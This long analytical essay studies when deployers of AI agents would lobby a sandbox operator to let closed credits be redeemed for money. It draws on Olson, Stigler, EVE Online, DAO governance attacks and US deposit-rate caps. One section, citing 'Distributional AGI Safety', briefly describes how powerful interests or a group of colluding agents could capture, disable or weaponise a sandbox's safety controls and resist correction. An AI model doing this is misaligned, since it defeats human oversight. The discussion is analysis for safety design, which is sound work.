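In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups organise to get what they want and others don't. In a large group whose members each have a small stake, each hopes another will do the lobbying, as Hirschman also observed. If one member has a very large stake, the lobbying may still happen, because that member's share of the benefit can exceed the whole cost.

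Suppose deployers hold credits with a face value of $100 million, and each $1 credit is worth 60 cents inside the closed economy (v = 0.6). A $500,000 campaign would raise the chance of redemption at par by 5 percentage points. Redemption would add 40 cents to each credit, or $40 million, so the campaign is worth $2 million to the holders together. A firm with 30 percent of the credits would gain $600,000, enough for it to fund the whole campaign itself. If 10,000 firms held equal balances, each would gain only $200 and none would pay for the campaign.

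This assumes holders have no other way to turn credits into money. If they can already sell credits for 80 cents each, redemption adds only 20 cents per credit, and every gain halves.

| Share of all credits | Expected gain with no other way out | Expected gain if credits already sell for 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
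| 0.01% | $200 | $100 |

If firms could sell credits on that unofficial market, even the largest firm would not fund the campaign by itself. But a firm trying to sell $30 million of credits would probably push the price well below 80 cents, so the market would work better for small holders than for large ones.

The calculation also leaves out future earnings. A firm that expects to earn another $30 million of credits next year has more reason to lobby than its present balance alone would give it.

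Large holders might lobby only for themselves, though. An operator that could never find $100 million for redemption might find $30 million for one "strategic partner". A private exemption would benefit that partner as much as a general reform and cost the operator less. The other deployers would get nothing, and less money would be left for them if the operator later opened the exchange.

Small holders can organise if an association gives its members something that outsiders don't get, which Olson called a selective incentive. An association of deployers could sell its members cheap insurance or security audits and spend part of their fees on lobbying.

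### Why capture is usually partial

Olson's theory explains who asks for favourable rules, and George Stigler's 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, explains why regulators grant them. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply, while most voters have too little at stake in any one rule to keep track of it. A sandbox operator needs fees and skilled agents rather than votes, and a few large deployers may supply most of both.

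In 1976 Sam Peltzman pointed out that a regulator who wants support from several groups will rarely give one of them everything it wants. Raising the price wins support from producers and loses support from consumers. The regulator raises the price until another increase would lose as much support as it would win, which normally happens between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

Peltzman's theory suggests that an operator under pressure from deployers would partly open the boundary, letting money across for a fee or up to a monthly limit. But in his theory, consumers can vote against a politician who ignores them. The households that a crash among agents might hurt have no similar power over a private operator, so it may open the boundary further than the theory predicts.

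### EVE Online's elected council

EVE Online's players elect representatives to the Council of Stellar Management, which can advise the game's operator, CCP, but has no vote on the rules. After the first two elections, *EVE Online, the World's First Virtual Democracy?* (ABC News) reported that players chose nine members, whom CCP brought to Iceland. By 2016 the council had 14 members, and *The CSM 11 Summit 1 Meeting Minutes are out* (CCP Guard, 2016) called it an important advisory group.

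The council faced its hardest test in 2011, when CCP opened a shop selling very expensive vanity items. According to PC Gamer's *Eve Online emergency Incarna meeting*, players feared that the shop would later sell items that gave buyers an advantage. Leaks from inside the company, including an internal publication headed "Greed is Good?", made them angrier. They protested inside the game on a scale that PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage* calls unprecedented, and CCP summoned the council to Reykjavik.

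After two days, CCP announced that the shop would sell only vanity items and that the company would share its future plans with the council under a non-disclosure agreement. *Accord reached at CCP's special summit* (CCP Navigator, 2011) includes both sides' statements. CCP also said that it had never planned to sell anything else. If that is true, the players got a public promise but changed little about CCP's policy.

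These players wanted the operator to limit what money could do, so users don't always press for a more open economy. In a sandbox that gave everyone the same starting budget, small deployers might oppose a rule that let rich firms buy more credits.

The council also had to defend itself against suspicion that CCP had captured it. Its chairman, known as The Mittani, said in Gamereactor's *The Mittani Solar Spymaster* that some players treated any admission of CCP's business limits as a sign of "co-option". He later criticised CCP publicly, including for its senior managers' dealings with the council after the summit, according to PC Gamer's *Eve Online stellar council head hits out at CCP*. A council of deployers could lose its members' trust in the same way if it had to keep the operator's plans secret.

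### Compound's contested vote

Large holders have much more direct power where the currency comes with voting rights. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) governs Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can buy Compound's token, COMP, and use it to vote on the service's rules and treasury.

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by someone known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 COMP from Compound Finance's treasury into an investment product the group had designed. The tokens were worth about $24 million, or 5 percent of the treasury. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

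Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, traced the campaign to 29 addresses. These had withdrawn about 564,000 tokens from exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. The total almost exactly matches the number of yes votes. The borrowed tokens amounted to more than twice the winning margin, so the group would have lost without them.

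The timing mattered too. Two earlier versions had failed, and fewer people had voted against each new attempt. Opponents probably expected the third to fail as well. Then 82 percent of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes. Opponents who had not yet voted had no time to react, and their side lost by fewer than 50,000 votes. Each opponent had a small stake and relied on the others, a problem Olson would have recognised.

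The group had bought votes at a modest cost. Its 680,000 tokens were worth roughly $33 million at about $48 each, but it could return the borrowed ones and sell the rest. It paid only interest and trading fees, and took the risk that COMP would lose value. Bankless warned that the 499,000 tokens would then let the group decide later votes almost on its own.

It never received them, because two days after the vote Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a new plan for COMP holders, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024). The plan would distribute 30 percent of Compound's market reserves to people who locked up their tokens, in proportion to the amount locked, according to blocmates' *Compound ‘Governance Attack’ Whale Agrees to Revoke Proposal* (2024). As in the redemption example, a large holder had run the campaign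 and smaller holders stood to share the proceeds.

Many members called the vote an attack, but the group had followed Compound's rules, and the proposal on the voting site Tally promised COMP holders a passive income. A deployer that pressed for redemption could likewise truthfully claim that every other deployer would benefit, though the people who would bear the risk might not be voters.

### The takeover of Steem

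Steem is a blockchain for blogging and social media whose token holders elect 20 "witnesses" to run the network. On 14 February 2020 the chairman of Steemit, the company behind Steem's main site, announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron. The sale gave Sun the company's large block of tokens.

The witnesses feared that Sun would use those tokens to take control, so on 24 February they changed the software to freeze the tokens. In early March, Steemit and Tron replaced all 20 witnesses with their own. The exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex helped by voting for the change with tokens they held, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Exchanges generally hold tokens for their customers, so they may have voted with customers' tokens without the customers knowing.

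Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, and several Steemit employees resigned, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). The gap between the two slates then nearly closed, according to CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*. On 20 March the community's developers launched a copy of the chain called Hive rather than wait to win the original back. Binance and Huobi supported the launch, according to Cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020).

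Sun therefore captured the network but lost many of the people who made it valuable. A large deployer that took over a sandbox would be less likely to lose the other firms, because they probably couldn't leave as easily. People who leave a blockchain can copy it along with everyone's balance, but no rival venue would honour the old operator's credits.

### How common are dominant holders?

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Many small holders couldn't vote, because 36 of the DAOs require holders to register their tokens first, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of the tokens in public hands.

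Some holders gave up their votes so they could still sell their tokens. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many instead give their tokens to Convex, a middleman that locks them up and collects the profits for a fee. In return they get a substitute token that they can sell at any time, though often for much less than the original. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53 percent of the total.

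A firm that handled withdrawals for thousands of small deployers could gain influence over an operator in the same way. It might hold 30 percent of the credits without owning any of them, and it would benefit from a busy exchange with plenty of fees.

Tokens carry votes in all of these organisations, but a sandbox's credits don't have to. If they don't, a large deployer can't buy a majority and must win the operator over. That removes the quickest route to capture but leaves the slower ones that Stigler described.

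### What a captured operator could do

*Distributional AGI Safety* warns about capture for a different reason. Its proposed safeguards, such as identity checks, frozen accounts and emergency stops, need central machinery to enforce them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that whoever controls this machinery could disable it, bypass it or use it as a weapon. They say the captor could be powerful human interests or a group of agents that had together become an AGI.

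If the largest deployer could influence which accounts the operator froze, it could have a competitor's credits frozen for two weeks on suspicion of collusion and take over the competitor's customers. Even a deployer that wanted only to withdraw its money might weaken the checks that would catch a dangerous agent, because the same gate controls both. If owners had already captured the operator, their agents might not have to do it themselves.

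Tomašev and colleagues also propose limits on how much power and computing any agent, group of agents or owner can accumulate. Their main worry is that a dominant group would resist correction, but a limit would also affect when lobbying is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a firm needs 25 percent of the credits before it will pay for a $500,000 campaign alone. With a limit of 10 percent, three firms would have to share the cost. That is harder to arrange but still possible, since more than fifty multinationals formed a coalition to win the 2004 tax holiday.

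### What does the operator want?

Apart from any pressure on it, the operator has its own reasons to open an exchange or stay closed. An exchange would bring in withdrawal fees and attract deployers who refuse to work for closed credit. Staying closed keeps deployers' balances in the system and lets the operator avoid the licences and legal risks that come with redemption.

An operator can earn more from unspent balances than from withdrawal fees. Suppose it has sold all its credits for $100 million and keeps the money in bonds that pay 4 percent. While the economy is closed, it earns $4 million a year in interest. If it opens an exchange with a 5 percent fee and account holders withdraw $60 million, it collects $3 million in fees once, but its interest drops to $1.6 million a year. To make up the lost $2.4 million a year, it needs $48 million of withdrawals every year and an equal amount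 of new deposits to keep balances at $40 million.

A fast-growing operator might expect enough business to open the exchange without any lobbying. An operator whose market had stopped growing would do better to keep the exchange closed and keep earning interest on its bonds. An operator that had given its credits away would have no bonds to lose by opening the exchange.

In each of these cases, the operator's income doesn't depend on whether a crash would spread. Fees could lead it to open a gate that ought to stay shut, and interest could lead it to trap deployers' money when safety doesn't require it. A public agency would have less financial motive, although its staff might hope to work for a large deployer later.

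The conflict is worse if the operator is also the largest deployer, which could happen if an AI company ran a market where its own agents did much of the work. Suppose its agents hold $30 million of the $100 million in credits, and other firms' payments have built up a reserve of $40 million. If everyone redeemed together, each would get 40 cents on the dollar. If the operator's agents redeemed first, they would get full value and leave $10 million for the other $70 million of credits, or about 14 cents on the dollar.

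An operator that also held a large account could cash out the day before it restricted withdrawals, because it would know about the restriction before anyone else. It wouldn't have to break a rule to do this. Steemit was in a similar position, because it employed the network's lead developer and held a large block of tokens. Sun gained both when he bought the company.

### Separate control of the boundary

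One safeguard is to give control of the exchange to a body that earns nothing from withdrawals and holds no credits. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene. DAOs provide some evidence that this can work. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to win a vote. In each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out.

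Ten cases is a small sample, and the veto does not explain all of the failures. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 28 incidents at DAOs. At one of these DAOs, Indexed Finance, ordinary votes narrowly stopped a first attack in November 2023. A second attacker arrived within days with more tokens. The members' only defence was a proposal to permanently lock the remaining funds, and they eventually paid him about $10,000 to give up the attack.

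A guardian also has to pay attention. Yuan Finance had a guardian, but it let a malicious proposal through. A guardian can block good decisions too, so lobbyists would target it. Requiring several bodies to agree would help only if they were independent. If a campaign had an even chance of persuading each of three independent bodies, it would have a one-in-eight chance of persuading all three. If the bodies shared advisers or hoped for the same jobs, that chance could be close to one in two.

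Compound shows what can happen without a guardian. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) gave it five out of five for its handling of crises, partly because no insider had special powers. A year later, nobody could veto Humpy's proposal, and members have since appointed someone with that power.

### Publishing who asked for what

The operator could also publish records of its meetings with deployers. Other firms would then know who had asked for a private exemption and could object before it took effect. This would help most against the undisclosed favours that are easiest for an operator to grant.

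CCP's experience shows how easily such a rule can weaken. It published the minutes of the 2011 summit on 9 September, ten weeks after the meeting. Engadget's *CCP releases EVE's emergency CSM meeting minutes* (2011) quotes CCP's explanation that minutes are released only after both it and the council approve them. Both parties can edit the minutes, so the minutes won't reveal a deal between CCP and the council.

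There is little evidence that disclosure prevents capture. US companies had to report their lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday, but they got the holiday anyway. Secrecy is also risky, because anyone who hears of a rule change early can profit from it. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) cites research by Cong and colleagues finding that people who manage DAO proposals trade on what they know about them. Deployers who saw an operator's plans under a non-disclosure agreement, as EVE's council did, could buy credits cheaply just before redemption began.

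### Making rule changes wait

Delays have the clearest record. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction and used it to win a two-thirds majority at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. An emergency function let the attacker carry out the proposal at once. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Even a one-day delay would have defeated the plan, because the attacker had to repay the loan within the same transaction.

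A waiting period is less effective against someone who can hold on to the tokens. The Golden Boys built up their position over four months. Compound's delay before carrying out a decision gave members two days to negotiate with the group, but it had already won the vote.

Some DAOs go further and make voters lock up their tokens, so that anyone who harms the organisation shares the loss. Pahari and colleagues found no token-buying attacks on the DAOs that do this. A sandbox could similarly delay withdrawals by any deployer that had lobbied for looser rules. That would be hard to enforce, since the deployer could let an association lobby on its behalf.

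A delay would also cause trouble if the operator needed to tighten the boundary. If it announced that withdrawals would stop in 30 days, deployers would withdraw everything they could before then. It would make more sense to treat loosening and tightening differently. A rule that loosened the boundary could wait 90 days and need the consent of an independent body. A rule that tightened it could take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the same body renewed it. This would give deployers some protection against an operator that stopped withdrawals for its own benefit.

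## Does the pressure grow with the value inside, as it did in banking?

The deployers with the most credits have the most reason to lobby an operator, which suggests that pressure would grow as a sandbox filled up. US banking seems to be only a partial precedent for this. For almost fifty years the federal government limited the interest that banks could pay savers, and in 1980, after money had begun to move elsewhere, Congress voted to phase out the limits. The amount people had saved explains less of this change than how much they lost by leaving it in the bank, who held it and how easily they could move it.

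### The ceiling and the gap

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and required the Federal Reserve to cap the rates banks paid on savings, which it did through a rule called Regulation Q. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) explains that the caps had little effect until the late 1960s, because market rates were generally below them. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings, while Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) paid less than 0.25 percent. The cap therefore cost savers nothing, however large their balances were.

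In 1966 Congress extended the caps to savings and loan associations, which took in savings and lent them as mortgages. These associations and the savings banks, together known as thrifts, could pay slightly more than commercial banks. People in the industry called this advantage the differential.

Then market rates rose. Irvine Sprague, who chaired the agency that insures bank deposits, told a House committee that the six-month Treasury bill had paid 5.25 percent in 1976, the same as the cap on a thrift's ordinary passbook account (Sprague, 1979). By March 1979 the bill paid 9.457 percent, and the cap was still 5.25. A saver with $5,000 in a passbook account had therefore gone from losing nothing to losing about $210 a year. At a market rate of 12 percent, the same saver would lose $337.50 a year, and a saver with $100 would lose $6.75. As in the cash-out formula, a larger balance increases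 the loss only if there is a gap between the market rate and the cap.

### Large depositors first

Few people would spend an afternoon moving their savings to gain $6.75 a year. Citing the experience of early 1978, Sprague told the committee that large depositors were more likely than small ones to move their money when market rates rose above the caps.

Regulators had already lifted the interest rate caps on certificates of deposit (savings left in a bank for a fixed term) of $100,000 or more, for short terms in 1970 and for longer ones in 1973. Sprague said the aim was to keep these large depositors from taking their money elsewhere. In 1978 regulators added a $10,000 certificate whose rate followed that of the Treasury bill. The table uses figures from Sprague's testimony to show what each kind of saver could earn in March 1979.

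| Size of deposit | Rate available |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | About 10.5% for six months |
| $10,000 or more | About 9.5% for six months |
| Less than $10,000 | 5% at a bank or 5.25% at a thrift; 6–8% for terms of a year or more |

Small savers could not buy Treasury bills instead, because in 1970 the government had raised the minimum purchase from $1,000 to $10,000. In his 1976 lecture *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, the economist Edward Kane lists higher minimums among the measures the authorities needed to maintain the caps. In the cash-out formula, raising the minimum was like raising the fixed cost, F, beyond what small savers could pay.

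Money market mutual funds let small savers get around the minimums. A fund could pool $5,000 from each of twenty savers to buy a $100,000 certificate that none of them could buy alone. Many funds also let customers write checks. By December 1975 the funds held $3.7 billion, and Kane expected them to double or triple in size as market rates rose and more households heard of them. Federal Reserve History confirms that they grew quickly in the 1970s.

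### Who wanted to keep the ceilings?

The banking industry was divided over the caps. Large banks wanted to abolish them because they were losing their more sophisticated customers. Small banks and thrifts mostly defended the caps, with support from realtors, builders and labour unions, who wanted thrifts to keep lending for housing. Thrifts also wanted to offer checking accounts that paid interest. But *Upending the New Deal Regulatory Regime* (2022), which tracks a decade of testimony to Congress, quotes a leader of the US League of Savings Associations saying in 1979 that they would rather go without these accounts than lose the differential.

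The League also sued on behalf of about 4,400 associations to stop regulators from loosening the rules on withdrawals from savings accounts (opinion in *United States League of Savings Ass'n v. Board of Governors*, Gasch, 1978). The home builders' association filed a brief supporting the League, and the American Bankers Association filed one supporting the regulators.

The thrifts' fear was reasonable, because they had lent savers' money out in long-term mortgages. A thrift earning 7 percent on its mortgages would make a profit if it paid savers 5.25 percent, but would lose money if it paid 9.5 percent. Sprague expected that if the minimum for the market-rate certificate fell from $10,000 to $1,000, most fixed-term accounts would switch to it. The thrifts would then pay far more for money they already had. A sandbox operator that had spent the dollars it received for credits would be in a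 similar position, because it could not afford to give deployers what they asked for.

The defenders kept opposing repeal, but concern about the treatment of small savers eventually prevailed, according to Federal Reserve History. The early exemption for large deposits had made the unfairness easy to see, and by 1979 Senator William Proxmire was calling it "discrimination against small savers". AARP, which represents retired people, and the Gray Panthers, a campaign group for older Americans, organised letter-writing campaigns against the caps.

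*Much Ado about Regulation Q*, a conference paper based on the archives of the Gray Panthers and of Citibank's chief executive, argues that Citibank helped to build this movement. The bank put up posters in its branches and bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling savers that regulation was costing them money. After meeting Citibank executives, representatives of the Gray Panthers made the same arguments to Congress. Citibank had money and a large stake in the outcome, but the pensioners' case was much more sympathetic.

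*Upending the New Deal Regulatory Regime* doubts that consumer groups were decisive. It gives more weight to the congressional reforms of the 1970s, which strengthened party leaders and let them pass a bill that the House banking committee had repeatedly blocked. The two explanations are compatible, since a campaign can create pressure for years without getting a law passed.

The delay was long. In 1972 a presidential commission recommended phasing out the caps, but Congress had extended the authority for them thirteen times by 1979, according to Sprague. That October the Senate voted 57 to 38 against a substitute bill that had no phase-out, according to Voteview. The 1980 law scheduled a phase-out to finish by 1986. In 1982, with market rates still high, Congress sped this up by creating an account on which banks could pay market rates immediately.

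Business customers waited much longer, until 2011, for the ban on interest on their checking accounts to end, although many had far larger balances than pensioners did. Kane's lecture suggests that they had little reason to fight the ban because they could easily get around it. Banks gave valued customers cheap services and favourable loans instead of interest. For large accounts, some banks also used computers to turn spare cash into short-term loans to the bank, which could legally earn interest.

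Deployers are more like those businesses than like pensioners. So if a sandbox has rich deployers and a cheap unofficial exit, a lot of money might leave it with little lobbying.

### Kane's cycle of control and avoidance

Kane thought the deposit caps followed a pattern common to many economic controls. A group that dislikes a market's results persuades the government to restrict it. The people affected find ways around the restriction, and officials extend the rules to cover them. People then look for new ways around the rules, and the cycle continues until the costs become so obvious that the control's supporters lose their majority.

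Banks offered savers free toasters and other gifts in place of interest, and regulators restricted the gifts. In 1974 companies proposed to sell floating-rate notes that holders could cash in every six months. Under threat of action by Congress, the companies agreed to make holders wait two years before cashing in. Kane compares this process to squeezing a balloon, which bulges wherever the hands are not holding it.

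In his account, pressure also grows with time, because the longer a control lasts, the more ways people find around it and the more widely they share them. The money leaving a sandbox could therefore increase even if the total inside stayed the same, as more firms learned the ways out.

Kane noticed that getting around a control can also create businesses that want to keep it. Money market funds attracted customers because the caps kept banks from matching their rates, so he expected the funds' lobbying to make the caps harder to remove. A broker that bought credits for 80 cents and resold them for 90 would also want the sandbox to stay closed, because nobody would sell to the broker if the operator began to redeem credits at face value.

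Kane was arguing against government controls on credit, and his two main examples, deposit caps and Prohibition, were both unpopular by the time he spoke. Controls that people readily accepted would fit his pattern less well. He also came to give technology a larger role. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, proposes that bank managers adapt faster than regulators, so regulation can fail when technology and markets change quickly. Ten years later, Kane (1991), in *Regulatory Competition and the “Generic” Financial-Services Firm*, called technological change the primary force breaking down the old divisions between financial markets. If he was right, cheaper ways to move money might have weakened the caps even if the gap in rates had been smaller.

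### The same total in many accounts or one

The cash-out formula shows that the pressure to withdraw credits depends heavily on how the total is divided among firms. In the earlier example, a firm gains 20 cents for each dollar of credits it withdraws, so it needs at least $100,000 of credits to cover a fixed cost of $20,000.

If a thousand firms each hold $10,000, as the data-cleaning firm does, there is $10 million inside, but nobody withdraws because each firm would pay a fixed cost of $20,000 to gain $2,000. If one firm holds the whole $10 million, it gains $2 million by withdrawing, or $1.98 million after the fixed cost. The table shows other cases.

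| Firms | Credits each | Total inside | Fixed cost for each firm | Total net gain from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million | $20,000 | None, so all stay |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100 million | $20,000 | None, so all stay |
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | $20,000 | $20 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | $20,000 | $1.98 million |
| 1,000 sharing one route | $10,000 | $10 million | $20 | $1.98 million |

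A sandbox that grows from $10 million to $100 million faces no new withdrawals if the growth comes from more small firms joining, but it may face a great many if its existing firms grow richer. The last row shows the effect of a money market fund, which lets a thousand small holders share one route out and together gain as much as a single large holder.

The gap matters just as much. If the net gain fell from 20 cents per dollar to 10, each firm with $200,000 inside would gain $20,000, which would only cover its fixed cost. The $20 million incentive in the third row would disappear, even though the firms would still have $200 million inside.

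Total value therefore predicts pressure poorly when leaving is expensive. But if the fixed cost fell to zero, the size of each account would no longer matter, and the firms' combined gain would be 20 cents times the total inside. Pressure would grow in proportion to the value in the sandbox, as long as the gap stayed the same. Automation could bring an agent economy closer to a zero fixed cost than banking ever was.

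### Would agents remove the inertia?

Many savers left money in accounts that paid less than market rates because moving it took effort. An agent could keep checking every hour for a better place to put the money.

McKinsey's *The end of inertia* claims that the technology already exists for an agent to notice an investment opportunity and act on it without asking its owner. It mentions Griffin, which has begun building a banking system designed around agents. Computer Weekly quotes a McKinsey estimate that $23 trillion of the world's $70 trillion in consumer deposits earns no interest. If 5 to 10 percent of that idle money moved to the best available rates, banks' total profits from deposits could fall by 20 percent or more. That is only about 2 to 3 percent of all consumer deposits, which suggests that banks earn a large share of these profits from customers who don't move their money.

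These are forecasts from a firm that sells advice to banks, not measurements of money that agents have moved. The evidence from agents' own wallets is also indirect. By 2026, owners were funding these wallets minutes before the first payment rather than months before. That shows money can move quickly once an agent has a use for it, but not that agents search for better returns.

Search is also only part of the cost. Suppose $15,000 of the $20,000 goes on finding and comparing buyers, and $5,000 on a lawyer. If an agent did all the searching for almost nothing, the balance needed to break even would fall from $100,000 to $25,000. Firms with $50,000 would start to leave, but the data-cleaning firm would stay. An operator could ban agents inside the sandbox from looking for exits, but a deployer could give the job to another agent outside.

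A route may stop being worthwhile if every agent finds it at once. If a thousand firms try to sell $10 million of credits to buyers who want only $1 million, the price will fall. In the example, the 20-cent gain disappears once the exit discount widens by another 20 percentage points. Some of the pressure would then lower the price of credits instead of increasing withdrawals.

Inertia also spreads withdrawals over time. Slow savers gave bankers years of warning, but automated search could remove that protection. Suppose leaving has no fixed cost, and fees and expected penalties take 20 cents of each dollar. A firm should then leave once a credit is worth less than 80 cents to it inside. Firms that value credits differently would reach that threshold at different times, but a general drop in the usefulness of credits could push many below it in one day.

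### How deployers differ from depositors

A saver with $5,000 in a passbook account had a legal right to withdraw all of it, and lost only the extra interest it could have earned elsewhere. A deployer with closed credits may have no legal claim to any dollars. With deposit rates capped at 5.25 percent and a market rate of 12 percent, a saver's deposit would take nearly six years to fall 30 percent behind the same sum invested at the market rate. The data-cleaning firm values a credit at 70 cents, so it takes a 30 percent loss as soon as it gets paid.

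The deployer therefore has more to gain than the bank saver did from each dollar it withdraws, but withdrawing is harder. The saver could move the whole deposit without losing any of it, so even a modest gap in rates could make moving worthwhile. A deployer would usually have to accept a discount on the money it takes out and might risk a penalty. Nobody has measured whether the larger gain would outweigh these obstacles.

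Banks also lobbied against a rule the government had imposed on them. In most proposed sandboxes, the operator would set the exchange rules itself, so it would have no reason to pay for a campaign against them. But if a regulator required every sandbox to stay closed, an operator losing deployers to open venues might finance a campaign against it in the name of small firms, much as Citibank supported the Gray Panthers.

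The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with banking is that an operator can change its rules much faster than the government could. Congress took eight years to act on the presidential commission's advice, and Sprague told the committee that the bank regulators could not responsibly change the caps one agency at a time. An operator controls every account and has its own money at stake, so Kane's account of slow officials is a poor guide to how it would act. It could start accepting credits as payment for model calls tomorrow, which would make the credits more useful and reduce owners' wish to take money out. It could also cut the withdrawal fee for a month or stop withdrawals altogether.

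But an operator that acts quickly could also provoke the rush to withdraw that it wanted to avoid. If it had frozen withdrawals once without warning, deployers would tell their agents to leave at the first sign of trouble. Savers in the 1970s had little reason to hurry, because the caps reduced the interest they earned but didn't stop them from withdrawing their savings.

### What an operator could measure

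The most direct measure of the pressure is the exit discount, which an operator could estimate from unofficial prices, as with Counter-Strike skins, or from a small official market. Suppose it auctioned $10,000 a week to deployers who bid in credits. If the dollars sold for 1.25 credits each, a credit would be worth 80 cents and the exit discount would be 20 percent. The losing bids would show how many other firms wanted to cash out and at what price. The auction would cost $520,000 a year and would let that much money out of the closed economy.

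The discount can also widen for different reasons, so the operator would need to know how many credits changed hands. A wider discount suggests that more holders want to leave if sales have risen, but that buyers have withdrawn if sales have fallen, perhaps because the operator has started to punish them.

The operator should also track how much the largest owners hold, counting all of each legal owner's accounts together. Suppose ten firms hold $500,000 each and 500 firms hold $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. With the same gain of 20 cents per dollar and fixed cost of $20,000, each large firm would gain $80,000 by leaving, and the small firms would stay. Half the money is therefore likely to leave. If a new broker let the small firms share a route out, the other half could follow even if each firm's holdings stayed the same, so the operator would need to revise its estimate of the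 fixed cost often.

The operator can easily count requests to withdraw, but may misread them. If it usually grants a tenth of what firms ask for, a firm that wants $1,000 will ask for $10,000. If it almost never grants anything, firms will stop asking, and the count will fall while their frustration grows. Locking the requested credits until the operator decides would discourage exaggeration, because a firm could not spend them in the meantime. The operator could also record requests per firm, so that a rise caused by new members would not look like growing discontent among the old ones.
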